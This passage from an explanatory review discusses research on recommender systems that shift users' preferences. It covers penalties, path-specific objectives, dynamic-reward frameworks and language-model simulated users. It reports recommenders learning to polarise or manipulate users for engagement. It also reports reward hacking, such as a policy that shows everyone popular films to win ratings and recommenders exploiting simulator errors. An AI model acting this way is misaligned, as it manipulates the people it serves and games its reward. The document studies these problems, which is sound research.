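Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one by concentrating users in one region of the circle. Under random slates, these users would have drifted towards the other peak. An item picked at random scores 0 on average, and the items these users ended up with were no better than that by their initial preferences and worse by the preferences they would have developed under random slates.

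The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement considerably. The paper describes the loss as slight, yet engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The penalised policy also produced less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one, so a platform would have lost less engagement by giving up long-horizon training altogether.

Penalising the myopic policy didn't involve this trade-off, since it raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20 and improved both of the other scores. An unpenalised myopic policy can leave users with preferences that are harder to satisfy, and in this simulation the penalty happened to prevent some of the resulting losses. Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of penalised myopic policies as somewhat arbitrary, so the improvement may not carry over to other settings.

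The penalised long-horizon policy scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). Users' preferences had shifted somewhat, and the policy was recommending items that would have suited them better before. This made the distance from their initial preferences negative, which the objective rewarded. On a real platform, such a policy could keep recommending war films to someone who had lost interest in them.

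Scoring by initial preferences doesn't always discourage change, either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that maximised his initial preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, even though this would change what he wanted and make him miserable.

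### Training and scoring on the same measure

The penalised policy was scored on the three quantities it had been trained to maximise, so its high sum of 16.05 shows that the training worked but not that users were better off. To show that, the experiment would need a separate measure of how users were doing, which the simulation doesn't contain.

Carroll and colleagues also plotted users' preferences over time and found that the penalty kept them closer to users' initial and natural preferences, which confirms that it affects preferences as well as scores. But nothing in the simulation makes a preference at 270 degrees worse than one at 80, and users who reach 270 enjoy their picks more. The case against moving them there depends on what the directions might represent, and Carroll and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a political axis.

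The tables also leave out the random recommender. Evenly mixed slates would give users at 80 degrees about 4.5 units of engagement over ten steps, by the earlier calculation, and users who start near 130 degrees are probably less predictable at first. If the sessions lasted ten steps, the penalised long-horizon policy's 5.28 may be only modestly better than a random selection.

### Estimates that favour the policy with the worst effects

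A real platform would need a learned user model. Carroll and colleagues simulated 10,000 user histories, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 to train a network and 2,500 to check it. On the held-out histories, the network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation based on the true rules of change. It also predicted well how the preferences of 1,000 users would change under random slates.

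The second test was fairly easy because many of the recommendations in the logs were nearly random. The random recommender always shows the evenly mixed slate, and half of the histories came from a policy that showed this same slate 80% of the time. It therefore made up 40% of all the slates in the logs. If the slates were drawn independently, about 540 of the 10,000 histories would have contained only that slate, so the network had already been trained on some users who developed under the "new" policy.

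In the next, more demanding experiment, the researchers trained long-horizon policies either on the test users or on the learned model, then compared each policy's true sum of the three scores with the learned model's estimate of it.

| Policy | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Test users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised | Test users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
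| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised policy trained on the learned model scored 15.52 with the test users, nearly as much as the one trained on them directly. Without a penalty, the policy trained on the learned model earned less engagement than the one trained on the test users (6.40 against 7.49) and moved people further from their initial preferences.

The estimates were close for the penalised policies but much too high for the others. For the unpenalised policy trained on the learned model, the estimated sum was more than double the true one. Its estimated score by natural preferences was 1.48, which suggests items somewhat better than random. The true score was −1.83, so a platform relying on the estimate to detect problems would have had no warning.

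This is probably because the logs contain few histories like the ones an unpenalised policy creates. Half of the logged histories switch at random among 72 kinds of concentrated slate, and the rest consist mostly of evenly mixed slates. Hardly any user in the logs saw ten slates in a row that pushed her the same way, so the network had to extrapolate, and it seems to have underestimated how far such a user would move. Penalised policies keep users closer to the histories in the logs, where the network's predictions are better.

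Carroll and colleagues stress that the learned model's estimates still rank the policies correctly, which is true whenever a penalised policy is compared with an unpenalised one, where the gap is very large. But the estimates rank the penalised policy trained on the learned model above the penalised policy trained on the test users, which has the higher true score. The differences are small, about half a point in the true scores and 0.3 in the estimates, but larger than the reported sampling error. An engineer choosing between fairly similar policies would want a more accurate model.

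### Are random slates natural?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but its execution lacking. They object that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. If a recipe site gradually led him to like them, the penalty would count this against the site, because random recipes would probably not have had the same effect.

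They argue that a recommender has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, and could ask for consent before showing something likely to change what they prefer. They concede that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences instead.

Random slates may also influence people more than the word "natural" suggests. According to *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), earlier research found that users tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. A random slate also depends on the catalogue. If two thirds of the videos on a site promote gambling, about two thirds of a random slate will too, and the "natural" user's preferences will develop in response to that mix. The simulation avoids this problem by spreading its content evenly around the circle.

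Random slates are not always safe either. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) compared policies that accounted for harm with one that chose uniformly at random. On a data set for the action genre, the best policy had a click probability of 0.81 and a harm probability of 0.055, while the random policy had 0.49 and 0.162. A recommender that filters out harmful material could therefore look worse by the natural-shift measure only because it differs from a policy that doesn't filter it out.

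### When the choice model is wrong

The method attributes a change in what people pick to a change in their preferences, unless the choice model accounts for another cause. In the comedy example, suppose that adding a "recommended for you" label to comedies is enough to raise the rate at which people pick them from 58% to 74%. With a choice model that ignores labels, the method would infer that the share of users who prefer comedy had risen from 60% to 80%, although nobody's tastes had changed.

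The example is plausible. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found in a field experiment that recommendations raised consumption significantly more than exposure alone did. Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model in which a slate affects a user's pick only through its share of each item type.

In tests where the choice model had the wrong values of β, the preference estimates remained close to those of the exact calculation, though larger errors in β gave worse results. A wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less well, which could help engineers choose between candidate models. This wouldn't help with two models that predict the same choices but imply different preferences, and the tests varied only β, not the form of the model.

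A platform could avoid the choice model by comparing behaviour instead of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline policy, and it allows this substitution when preferences are hidden. But the platform then couldn't tell a viewer whose tastes had changed from one who was responding to a label. Carroll and colleagues considered the same option and pointed out that it gives up on recovering the hidden preferences, which was the purpose of the method.

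### Real data since 2022

No one seems to have published results from running the full method on real logs, and the companies that hold the necessary data have little reason to publish them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, and that perverse incentives discourage a concrete demonstration of manipulation.

Some researchers have studied preference change in public data on books. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks how readers move between categories, and its estimates of individual readers' preferences change in step with what they read. This shows that a model can follow such shifts, but doesn't separate the recommender's influence from other influences on what people read. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to examine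 whether Amazon's recommendations have made it harder for readers to change their preferences over the years. The study uses only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses, and trends over time can't show what the same readers would have come to like without the recommendations.

The closest public data to the random baseline is *KuaiRand* (2022), a set of logs from 15 recommendation policies that includes videos shown at random to about 27,000 users. These videos could help researchers test a choice model, because the recommender didn't choose them. But as *When Category Means Move* (2026) explains, the random videos were inserted into ordinary recommendation lists, at an average of about 33 per user, and no group received only random ones. The data therefore can't show how anyone's preferences develop under random slates alone. To find out, a platform would have to show some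 users nothing but random videos for weeks or months, and many of them would probably leave.

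## Objectives that remove the gain from changing users

Designers can penalize a recommender for changing users' preferences, or they can stop rewarding it for the change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose the second approach, training a recommender on the reward it would have earned if its recommendations had no effect on what users want. Such a recommender gains nothing by changing people's preferences, but it also has no incentive to avoid changing them by accident.

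### Leaving out one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of a user's state *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are a likely example, since few people would trust a media company to decide what its readers should believe. The designer chooses which parts to treat as delicate. The recommender can still earn reward by influencing the others, such as a user's loyalty to the site.

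Kasirzadeh and Evans argued that a platform could remove the route from recommendations through opinions to clicks only by giving up engagement rewards or planning ahead. The path-specific objective keeps both and leaves the route out of the calculation. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z(ā) the values that the delicate variables would take after the default. The recommender maximises

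E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward. In words, it predicts the clicks that would follow from a if the user's preferences developed as they would have under the default.

Suppose a news site makes two recommendations to a reader who starts out moderate. If the first is an alarming story, she becomes a partisan before the second. Any other article leaves her moderate. The table shows her chance of clicking each article.

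| Article | While moderate | While partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced news | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Partisan commentary | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Alarming story | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the ordinary objective, showing balanced news twice yields 0.8 expected clicks. Showing an alarming story and then partisan commentary yields 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, so the recommender polarises the user.

Suppose the path-specific objective's default is balanced news, which leaves the reader moderate. The alarming story followed by commentary then scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, because the calculation uses a moderate reader's chance of clicking the commentary. Showing balanced news both times still scores 0.8, so the recommender does that, and the site gets 0.2 fewer clicks on average.

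The path-specific recommender has no reason to polarise readers, but it still responds to changes it didn't cause. If a friend turned the reader into a partisan after the first recommendation and before the second, the recommender would show her the commentary, because each new decision starts from the preferences she has by then. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10 instead of 1. A path-specific agent goes the long way round, but takes the short path if the person happens to fall in.

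### Drift without an incentive

The objective requires designers to estimate what users' preferences would have been under the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences develop on their own, or assume that preferences don't change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three on a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Their trusted policy recommended topics at random, and their rule made each type of reader slightly more interested in its favourite topic at every step. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, assuming that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

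The path-specific objective changed only the scores used to decide which recommenders to copy, while the networks kept learning to predict interests. Over runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, and the simulated random policy did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The paper shows the reduction in drift in a chart but gives no number for it in the text.

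None of the three versions stopped the drift, because accurate recommendations reinforce these readers' interests even if the recommender gets no credit for it.

The two-step example shows the same thing if partisan commentary also turns moderates into partisans and a moderate reader clicks it with probability 0.45. With her preferences held at moderate, two pieces of commentary score 0.90 and two pieces of balanced news score 0.80, so the path-specific recommender shows the commentary and she becomes a partisan. Under the account in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it obtain reward, so the recommender has polarised her unintentionally, though the effect on her is the same as if it had done so intentionally.

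Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and face influences that pull in many directions. They consider proving stability an open problem.

### What the platform has to know and give up

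The calculation depends on how a reader would behave in a situation that can't occur. In the example, the site needs to know whether she would click the second article if she had read the alarming story but her opinions had developed as if she hadn't. A live trial could show the story to half the readers, but those readers would have whatever opinions the story gave them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify such effects without further assumptions.

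A simulator can supply the answer, because a programmer can hold the simulated reader's opinions fixed. But the platform then needs a causal model of its users and a way to observe their beliefs. For example, if the model underestimates how much a default policy would change people, the recommender will train on the wrong preferences. The objective prevents one kind of unwanted strategy, but it doesn't stop the recommender from exploiting errors in the simulator.

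Even with a perfect model, the platform can lose long-term benefits that it shares with users. If a designer applied the objective to the chocolate-and-kale model and treated satisfaction as delicate, the recommender would lose its incentive to keep the user satisfied and would always show chocolate, as a myopic recommender does.

The designer could avoid this by treating tastes as delicate and satisfaction as an ordinary variable. The distinction is harder to draw on a real site. For instance, a reader's trust in a news outlet might grow because the outlet is accurate or because it has taught her to distrust every other source.

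### Reward functions that change with the user

The path-specific objective also assumes that the preferences a user would have had under the default are the right ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues question this kind of assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They extend the usual Markov decision process so that the person's evaluations can change along with the rest of the world.

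Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of cognitive states Θ, a transition probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probability covers changes in θ as well as in s, so an action can change how she will evaluate later actions.

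Each reward function also applies to events while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person, for instance, can have views about what a bar should serve her when she is drunk. If one policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, the designer can use that policy. Otherwise the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to decide which of her evaluations count.

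In the paper's main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who dislikes them at first. He scores each step 10 if the recommender leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one makes him a believer, who scores a step 100 if the recommender shows him another and −100 if it leaves him alone. If it leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original views. The table adds up the scores over three steps by three standards.

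| Whose preferences count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences at every step | 30 | −300 |
| Current preferences at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final preferences at every step | 30 | 300 |

The case for using current preferences is that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement already use this standard implicitly, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. In Bob's case, the standard favours converting him if there are at least three steps, because the first conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than leaving him alone and each later one scores 90 points more.

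Judging recommendations by users' final preferences is appealing because people often understand what they want better after some experience. A platform could approximate this standard by asking departing subscribers to rate everything they had watched. But the standard gives no weight to Bob's original objection. It favours converting him even if the recommender has only one step, and the original Bob would score that step at −100 while the converted Bob would score it at 100.

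Using initial preferences protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he was already a believer when the platform recorded his preferences, the recommender scores −300 for leaving him alone for three steps and 300 for showing him more conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the recommender would try to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They point out that updating the recorded preferences from time to time may not help, because Bob, as a believer, would keep asking for conspiracy theories.

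Serving a user's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets a better immediate response than news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender that serves her initial preferences shows clickbait at every step, because her later disappointment doesn't count. The same happens if it serves the preferences she would have had without its influence. If it serves her current preferences, it shows news until the last step, then clickbait. As with chocolate and kale, serving current preferences invites manipulation but also gives the recommender a reason to keep the user's trust.

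### Can the scores be added up?

Bob goes from 10 points a step to 100 when he becomes a believer, so a defender of current preferences could say that he is better off. This treats points before and after the change as equal in value, even though Bob had dreaded becoming a believer.

Carroll and colleagues use another example to show how much depends on that assumption. A person gives 5 points to a step at which the system leaves her alone and 0 to one at which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. If each step is scored by her preferences at the time, leaving her alone for three steps earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A recommender that maximizes this total will therefore influence her, even though she prefers being left alone both before and after her preferences change.

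If the scores measure well-being, she is 30 points better off, and some people would accept the influence for that reason. If they only record how she ranks the options or how often she clicks, the total means very little. Click counts are especially unreliable because a person who has become more compulsive will also click more. Carroll and colleagues doubt that current ways of learning people's preferences are accurate enough for such comparisons, and they would respect the preference that both selves share.

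Making the recommender myopic leaves open whose preferences count, and it can be hard to tell whether a recommender is myopic at all. Suppose a platform picks whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, records what happens, updates its predictions and repeats. Each update estimates the long-term value of the current policy, and each new round of choices improves on that policy, even though the system appears to make one choice at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the best long-horizon policy. They cite YouTube's 2016 system as optimising session watch time this way, but add that prediction errors, changing conditions and extra filters may weaken the effect on real platforms.

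### When people want to be changed

The numbers in Bob's example also apply to a very different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 points. Once she starts exercising, she feels energetic and rates the nudge at 100. A trainer that serves her initial preferences would leave her on the couch, while one that serves her current or final preferences would get her to exercise.

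Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general rule based only on mathematical structure can do both, because the two cases have the same structure. The designer has to know something about the content of the change or how it comes about. One could also argue for leaving Diana alone, because tired people are entitled to rest without being bothered by an app.

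The same problem arises whenever someone acquires a taste. A listener who finds free jazz unpleasant may come to love it after a dozen albums and be grateful that a music service kept suggesting it. Those suggestions were mistakes if judged by her initial preferences. The purpose of education and therapy is often to change how people think, so a system that gets no reward for such changes would have little incentive to do its job.

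Trying to satisfy a user's initial or current preferences can have strange results, as a thought experiment based on the cooking game *Overcooked* shows. A human and a robot make soup together, and the human comes to prefer whichever task she does. At first she cares only about the team's score and serving soup. She could easily help the team by dropping an onion in a pot on her way across the kitchen, but she would then like adding onions as much as serving. A robot that tried to satisfy her initial preferences would have a reason to block her. A robot that tried to satisfy her current preferences might instead block the plates until she switched to adding onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so she could do her preferred task more often.

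Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test that allows some influence. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the reward function for cognitive state θ. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one cognitive state without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would disagree about which career is best, but all agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

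Only inaction passes the test for Bob and Diana. The same would be true for the jazz listener if she scored the albums the way Diana scores nudges. The test avoids what the person herself would consider harm, but it also rules out many changes she would later be glad of. It is also unclear what inaction means for a recommender, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

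Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are invented, so they show that these failures are possible but not that they are common. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

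### Slower changes and better reasons

The caps on preference shift in *Constructive Alignment* would allow gradual change. For example, with a cap of 0.3 on the total shift and 0.01 on the shift in a single step, a system would need at least thirty steps to reach the total cap. A listener could acquire a taste for jazz and have time to notice the change and object. But the caps would also allow a slow move towards conspiracy theories, because they limit the size of a change and not its direction. They also require the platform to estimate how preferences would have developed under the baseline, as the path-specific objective does.

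*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns moral judgements rather than tastes, considers why people's judgements change. It suggests that an AI system should follow people's later decisions if these reflect well-formed preferences, but may be right to ignore a change if people have stopped weighing all the information in front of them. A platform could use this distinction to tell Diana from Bob if it knew how each had come to think differently. In the study, the AI's performance differed significantly between categories of participants, so unstable preferences are also a practical problem.

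Users may also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models people who decide whether to consume each recommendation so as to limit how far their opinions drift. For example, a person could play a recommended jazz album if they wanted to develop a taste for jazz, and skip it otherwise. But this works only for people who notice that their opinions are drifting. The wish to limit drift is also an assumption of the model, so the model isn't evidence that real people have it.

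All of these approaches need evidence of what people want, and platforms get most of it from behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to people's second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Someone may watch a video only because it caught her eye, without preferring videos of that kind. If the platform records that choice as one of her initial preferences, a recommender designed to protect those preferences will keep showing her similar videos.

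## How simulated users compare with real people

The simulated users in the earlier cases follow rules that researchers wrote by hand or fitted to logs. Researchers now also use large language models as simulated users, because these models have learned from human writing how people talk about films, products and politics. Simulated users of either kind can differ from real users in how they respond to recommendations and in how recommendations change them. Researchers have far more evidence about how users respond than about how they change.

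### SUBER: a language model that rates films

*SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simulator in which a language model rates each recommendation and the rating serves as the reward. One simulated user, Emily, is a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror, and dislikes action and comedy. The program draws each user's age from US population figures and their job and hobby from lists, and a language model called Vicuna writes a description based on these details. For the users in the training runs, the team drew favourite genres from survey data to make tastes more diverse.

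When the recommender picks a film for Emily, a simulated user, the program searches her past ratings for the most similar films. In an example from the full version of *SUBER* (2024), the new film is *Broken English*, a drama about Croatian refugees in Auckland. The prompt contains Emily's description, her ratings for *Twelve Monkeys* (8), *Star Wars* (7) and *Top Gun* (6), and the new film's plot, genres, main actors and average rating of 6.6. The language model predicts that she will give it an 8. The program stores this rating with her others and passes it to the recommender as the reward.

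When the team let the model continue past the rating, it generated an explanation that Emily had enjoyed *Twelve Monkeys*, which it wrongly described as a drama and romance. During training, the program stops the model as soon as it produces a rating, so nobody sees mistakes like this.

A hand-written rule adds boredom. If Emily has watched a film n times and last saw it Δt steps ago, her rating r becomes

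max(1, r · q^(n/Δt)),

rounded to a whole number, where q is between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9, a film she would rate 8 falls to about 6.5 before rounding if she has seen it four times, most recently two steps ago. A policy therefore can't keep earning high ratings by repeating the same film.

Emily's description never changes, and Corecco and colleagues list users whose interests evolve as future work. They can add random noise to the ratings to imitate drifting tastes, but this noise, like the drift in RecoGym, doesn't depend on what the recommender shows. Recommendations can still affect later ratings through Emily's memory. If she has rated three war films highly, those ratings will appear in the prompt for the next war film and may raise its rating. A long-horizon policy could exploit this by choosing early films that lead her to rate later ones more highly. The team didn't test whether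 any policy did so, or whether real viewers' ratings depend on their past ratings in the same way.

### What SUBER's tests measure

Corecco and colleagues tested the simulated users in four ways. First, they created users who love one genre and dislike all others, and checked whether the model rated films in that genre high and the rest low. Second, they used people described as always rating high or always rating low, such as Ava, an 80-year-old who gives every book full marks out of gratitude to its author. Third, they filled a user's memory with high or low ratings for all but one film in a series, then asked the model to rate the remaining film. Finally, they compared the overall mix of ratings with that in MovieLens, a public collection of real people's film ratings.

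The table shows how the results for Mistral 7B, a small language model, varied with the prompt. In every column, 1 is a perfect score.

| Rating scale and prompt | Genres | High or low raters | Film series | Similarity to MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9, no examples, standard instructions | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0–9, no examples, custom instructions | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0–9, one example, custom instructions | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
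| 0–9, two examples, custom instructions | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1–10, two examples, custom instructions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| "One" to "ten", two examples, custom instructions | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The simulator did not work with a rating scale from 1 to 10. Language models process text in chunks, and this one can write "10" either as one chunk or as a "1" followed by a "0", which confuses the ratings. A simulated user that rated everything low would score 0.50 on each of the first three tests, because half of the right answers are low. A recommender trained on such users would learn nothing about their tastes, because of a formatting choice unrelated to human behaviour.

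The program worked best when it searched Emily's memory for her ratings of similar films, and badly when it retrieved her most recent ratings. Larger language models generally did better than smaller ones.

Only the MovieLens test involves real people, and it is easy to pass. A simulator that drew ratings at random from the overall MovieLens distribution, regardless of user or film, would get a perfect score. The other three tests check whether the model follows a description, which is necessary for a good simulated user but not enough to make one realistic.

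In a small study, the team asked colleagues to judge ten simulated ratings and their explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 4.47, Mistral 7B 3.80 and Vicuna 3.22. When the program picked a rating at random and had Vicuna write a justification, the result still scored 2.87. The judges assessed how plausible each answer sounded, because an imaginary viewer has no true rating to compare it with.

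The team then trained recommenders with four reinforcement learning algorithms for 1.6 million steps each. The best, A2C, received an average rating of 7.93, and about half of its recommendations matched the user's favourite genres. The worst, DQN, averaged 6.79, or 86% of A2C's rating, even though its personalisation score was zero, meaning it showed everyone practically the same list. One likely reason DQN still scored this well is that the prompt includes each film's average rating, so the language model can give well-reviewed films high marks whoever is watching.

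### Language-model users and real shoppers

A better test is to put a language model in the position of a particular person and compare its next action with theirs. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, did this with 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers, containing about 231,000 actions. The model received the current web page and everything the customer had done so far in the session, and had to predict the customer's next action, such as clicking a particular link, typing a search or closing the window.

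The best model that relied on prompting alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. A much smaller model trained on real sessions and machine-written reasons for each action was right 17.26% of the time, and was also better at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase.

These percentages may understate how good the simulators are. Suppose a shopper is equally likely to click any of ten links. Even a perfect simulation of her would pick the same link only 10% of the time, but it could still be excellent for training a recommender, because training depends more on getting the overall mix of responses right than on predicting each one. However, the smaller model's gain shows that real shoppers are more predictable than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy suggests.

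*AlignUSER* reports that personas made little difference to how well prompted models predicted users' actions. GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time with a persona and 22.1% without one, while the paper's best specially trained model reached 52.9%. Simulators like SUBER rely on personas to make users differ from one another, so their simulated users may act too much alike if personas have little effect on behavior.

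A persona trait can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users tastes and an activity level. The activity level was supposed to determine only how long they browsed, but the more active users also chose items that didn't match their tastes, apparently to keep browsing. Their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they visited, despite the poor matches. A platform that tested two recommenders on different mixes of personas could therefore prefer the worse one.

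### Simulated customers are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far, and it concerns customer service. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in a well-known test of customer service agents, a role usually given to language models. The people and 31 simulators dealt with the same agent on the same 165 tasks, such as rebooking a flight or returning an order. Three separate groups of people each did all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resemble one another.

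They combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four of these compare behaviour, using the formula

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H),

where M is how often the simulators do something and H is how often people do it. For example, if people express annoyance in 20% of messages and a simulator does so in 5%, the score is 40. The other two measures compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate the conversation.

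The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, gave all their information at the start, and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. They also rated conversations too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for instance, were too high by 18% of the scale.

The gap was much smaller for task success, where the best simulator had an average error of 0.096, compared with 0.081 between groups of people. A company that rewarded its agent only for completing tasks might therefore do reasonably well with that simulator. Rewarding the agent for the simulated customer's rating would be riskier. However, the study paid people to pursue assigned goals, while a recommender's users often have no goal and can leave at any time.

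Newer language models won't necessarily make better simulated users. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, models with greater general ability weren't reliably more realistic. A model trained to be a patient, helpful assistant may be bad at playing an impatient customer.

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers who were free to leave. The study used 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's automated sales agent and real parents, 793 of whom eventually paid. At three points in each conversation, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

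Simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than real ones for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 higher for parents who didn't. Among parents who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Chen concludes that the simulator fails mainly on customers who are losing interest.

Part of the difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations, but one is about to say "not now" and the other is about to ask the price and later pay. Nothing in the conversations distinguishes them, so a perfect simulator would give each reply half the time. On average, it would seem more interested than the first parent and less interested than the second. This could explain why telling the model that it might lose interest cut its overall bias to a fifth but hardly changed the difference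 between the two groups.

But a perfect simulator would be more reluctant than real buyers, and Chen's was slightly keener than they were, so some of its excess enthusiasm is real. The clearest sign is that simulated customers considered the offer after a sales pitch 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An agent trained on these simulated customers would probably learn to pitch too often, though Chen didn't train one.

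### Has a recommender exploited a language-model user?

No one seems to have published a clear case of a recommender that learned to exploit users simulated by a language model and then failed with real people. Most studies only measure how realistic the simulated users are.

In the closest recent work, *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), the reward comes from a different source, a model trained on past choices that scores each item for each user. Reinforcement learning adjusts a recommender to raise those scores. According to the paper's subtitle, what gets hacked is "the part that does not depend on the user". If the score partly reflects an item's general popularity, for example, the recommender can raise scores for all users by recommending popular items, much as DQN did in SUBER.

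*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model users to train a more elaborate recommender than SUBER's. The agent searches a catalogue, asks the user questions and tries again when the user rejects a product. The simulated user can be another language model or a copy of the recommender itself. A copy might share the recommender's mistakes and so fail to correct them. But the reward also depends on whether the agent finds the right product, so persuading an agreeable simulated user to accept the wrong one should earn a lower reward.

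*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested whether simulated users respond to bad recommendations as real people do. People discussed clothes with either a good or a deliberately bad recommender and reported how satisfied they were. All the simulators tested fell short of realistic behaviour, but those trained on data adapted better to unfamiliar recommenders than one that only followed a prompt. This is the right kind of test for a simulator used in training, because the recommender being trained will also behave in ways that the simulator's designers haven't seen.

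### Simulated newcomers on YouTube Music

Google had more success with a narrower task and no language model. New users of YouTube Music can scroll through a list of artists, select those they like, and press "Done" at any time. A *preference elicitation* policy chooses which artists to show based on the user's selections so far. Companies have good reason to simulate this step because people sign up only once, and a bad first impression may drive them away.

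Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, trained two neural networks on logs from the existing sign-up process. The first generates a newcomer's tastes, and learned to do so from the artists that real newcomers listened to most in the weeks after they signed up. The second uses these tastes and the session so far to determine whether the simulated user selects the next artist and whether she continues. The simulated users then went through YouTube Music's production software, so the results included the effects of its other components.

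The first test was of a new policy that favoured artists the user was likely to select. The table shows its effect compared with the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
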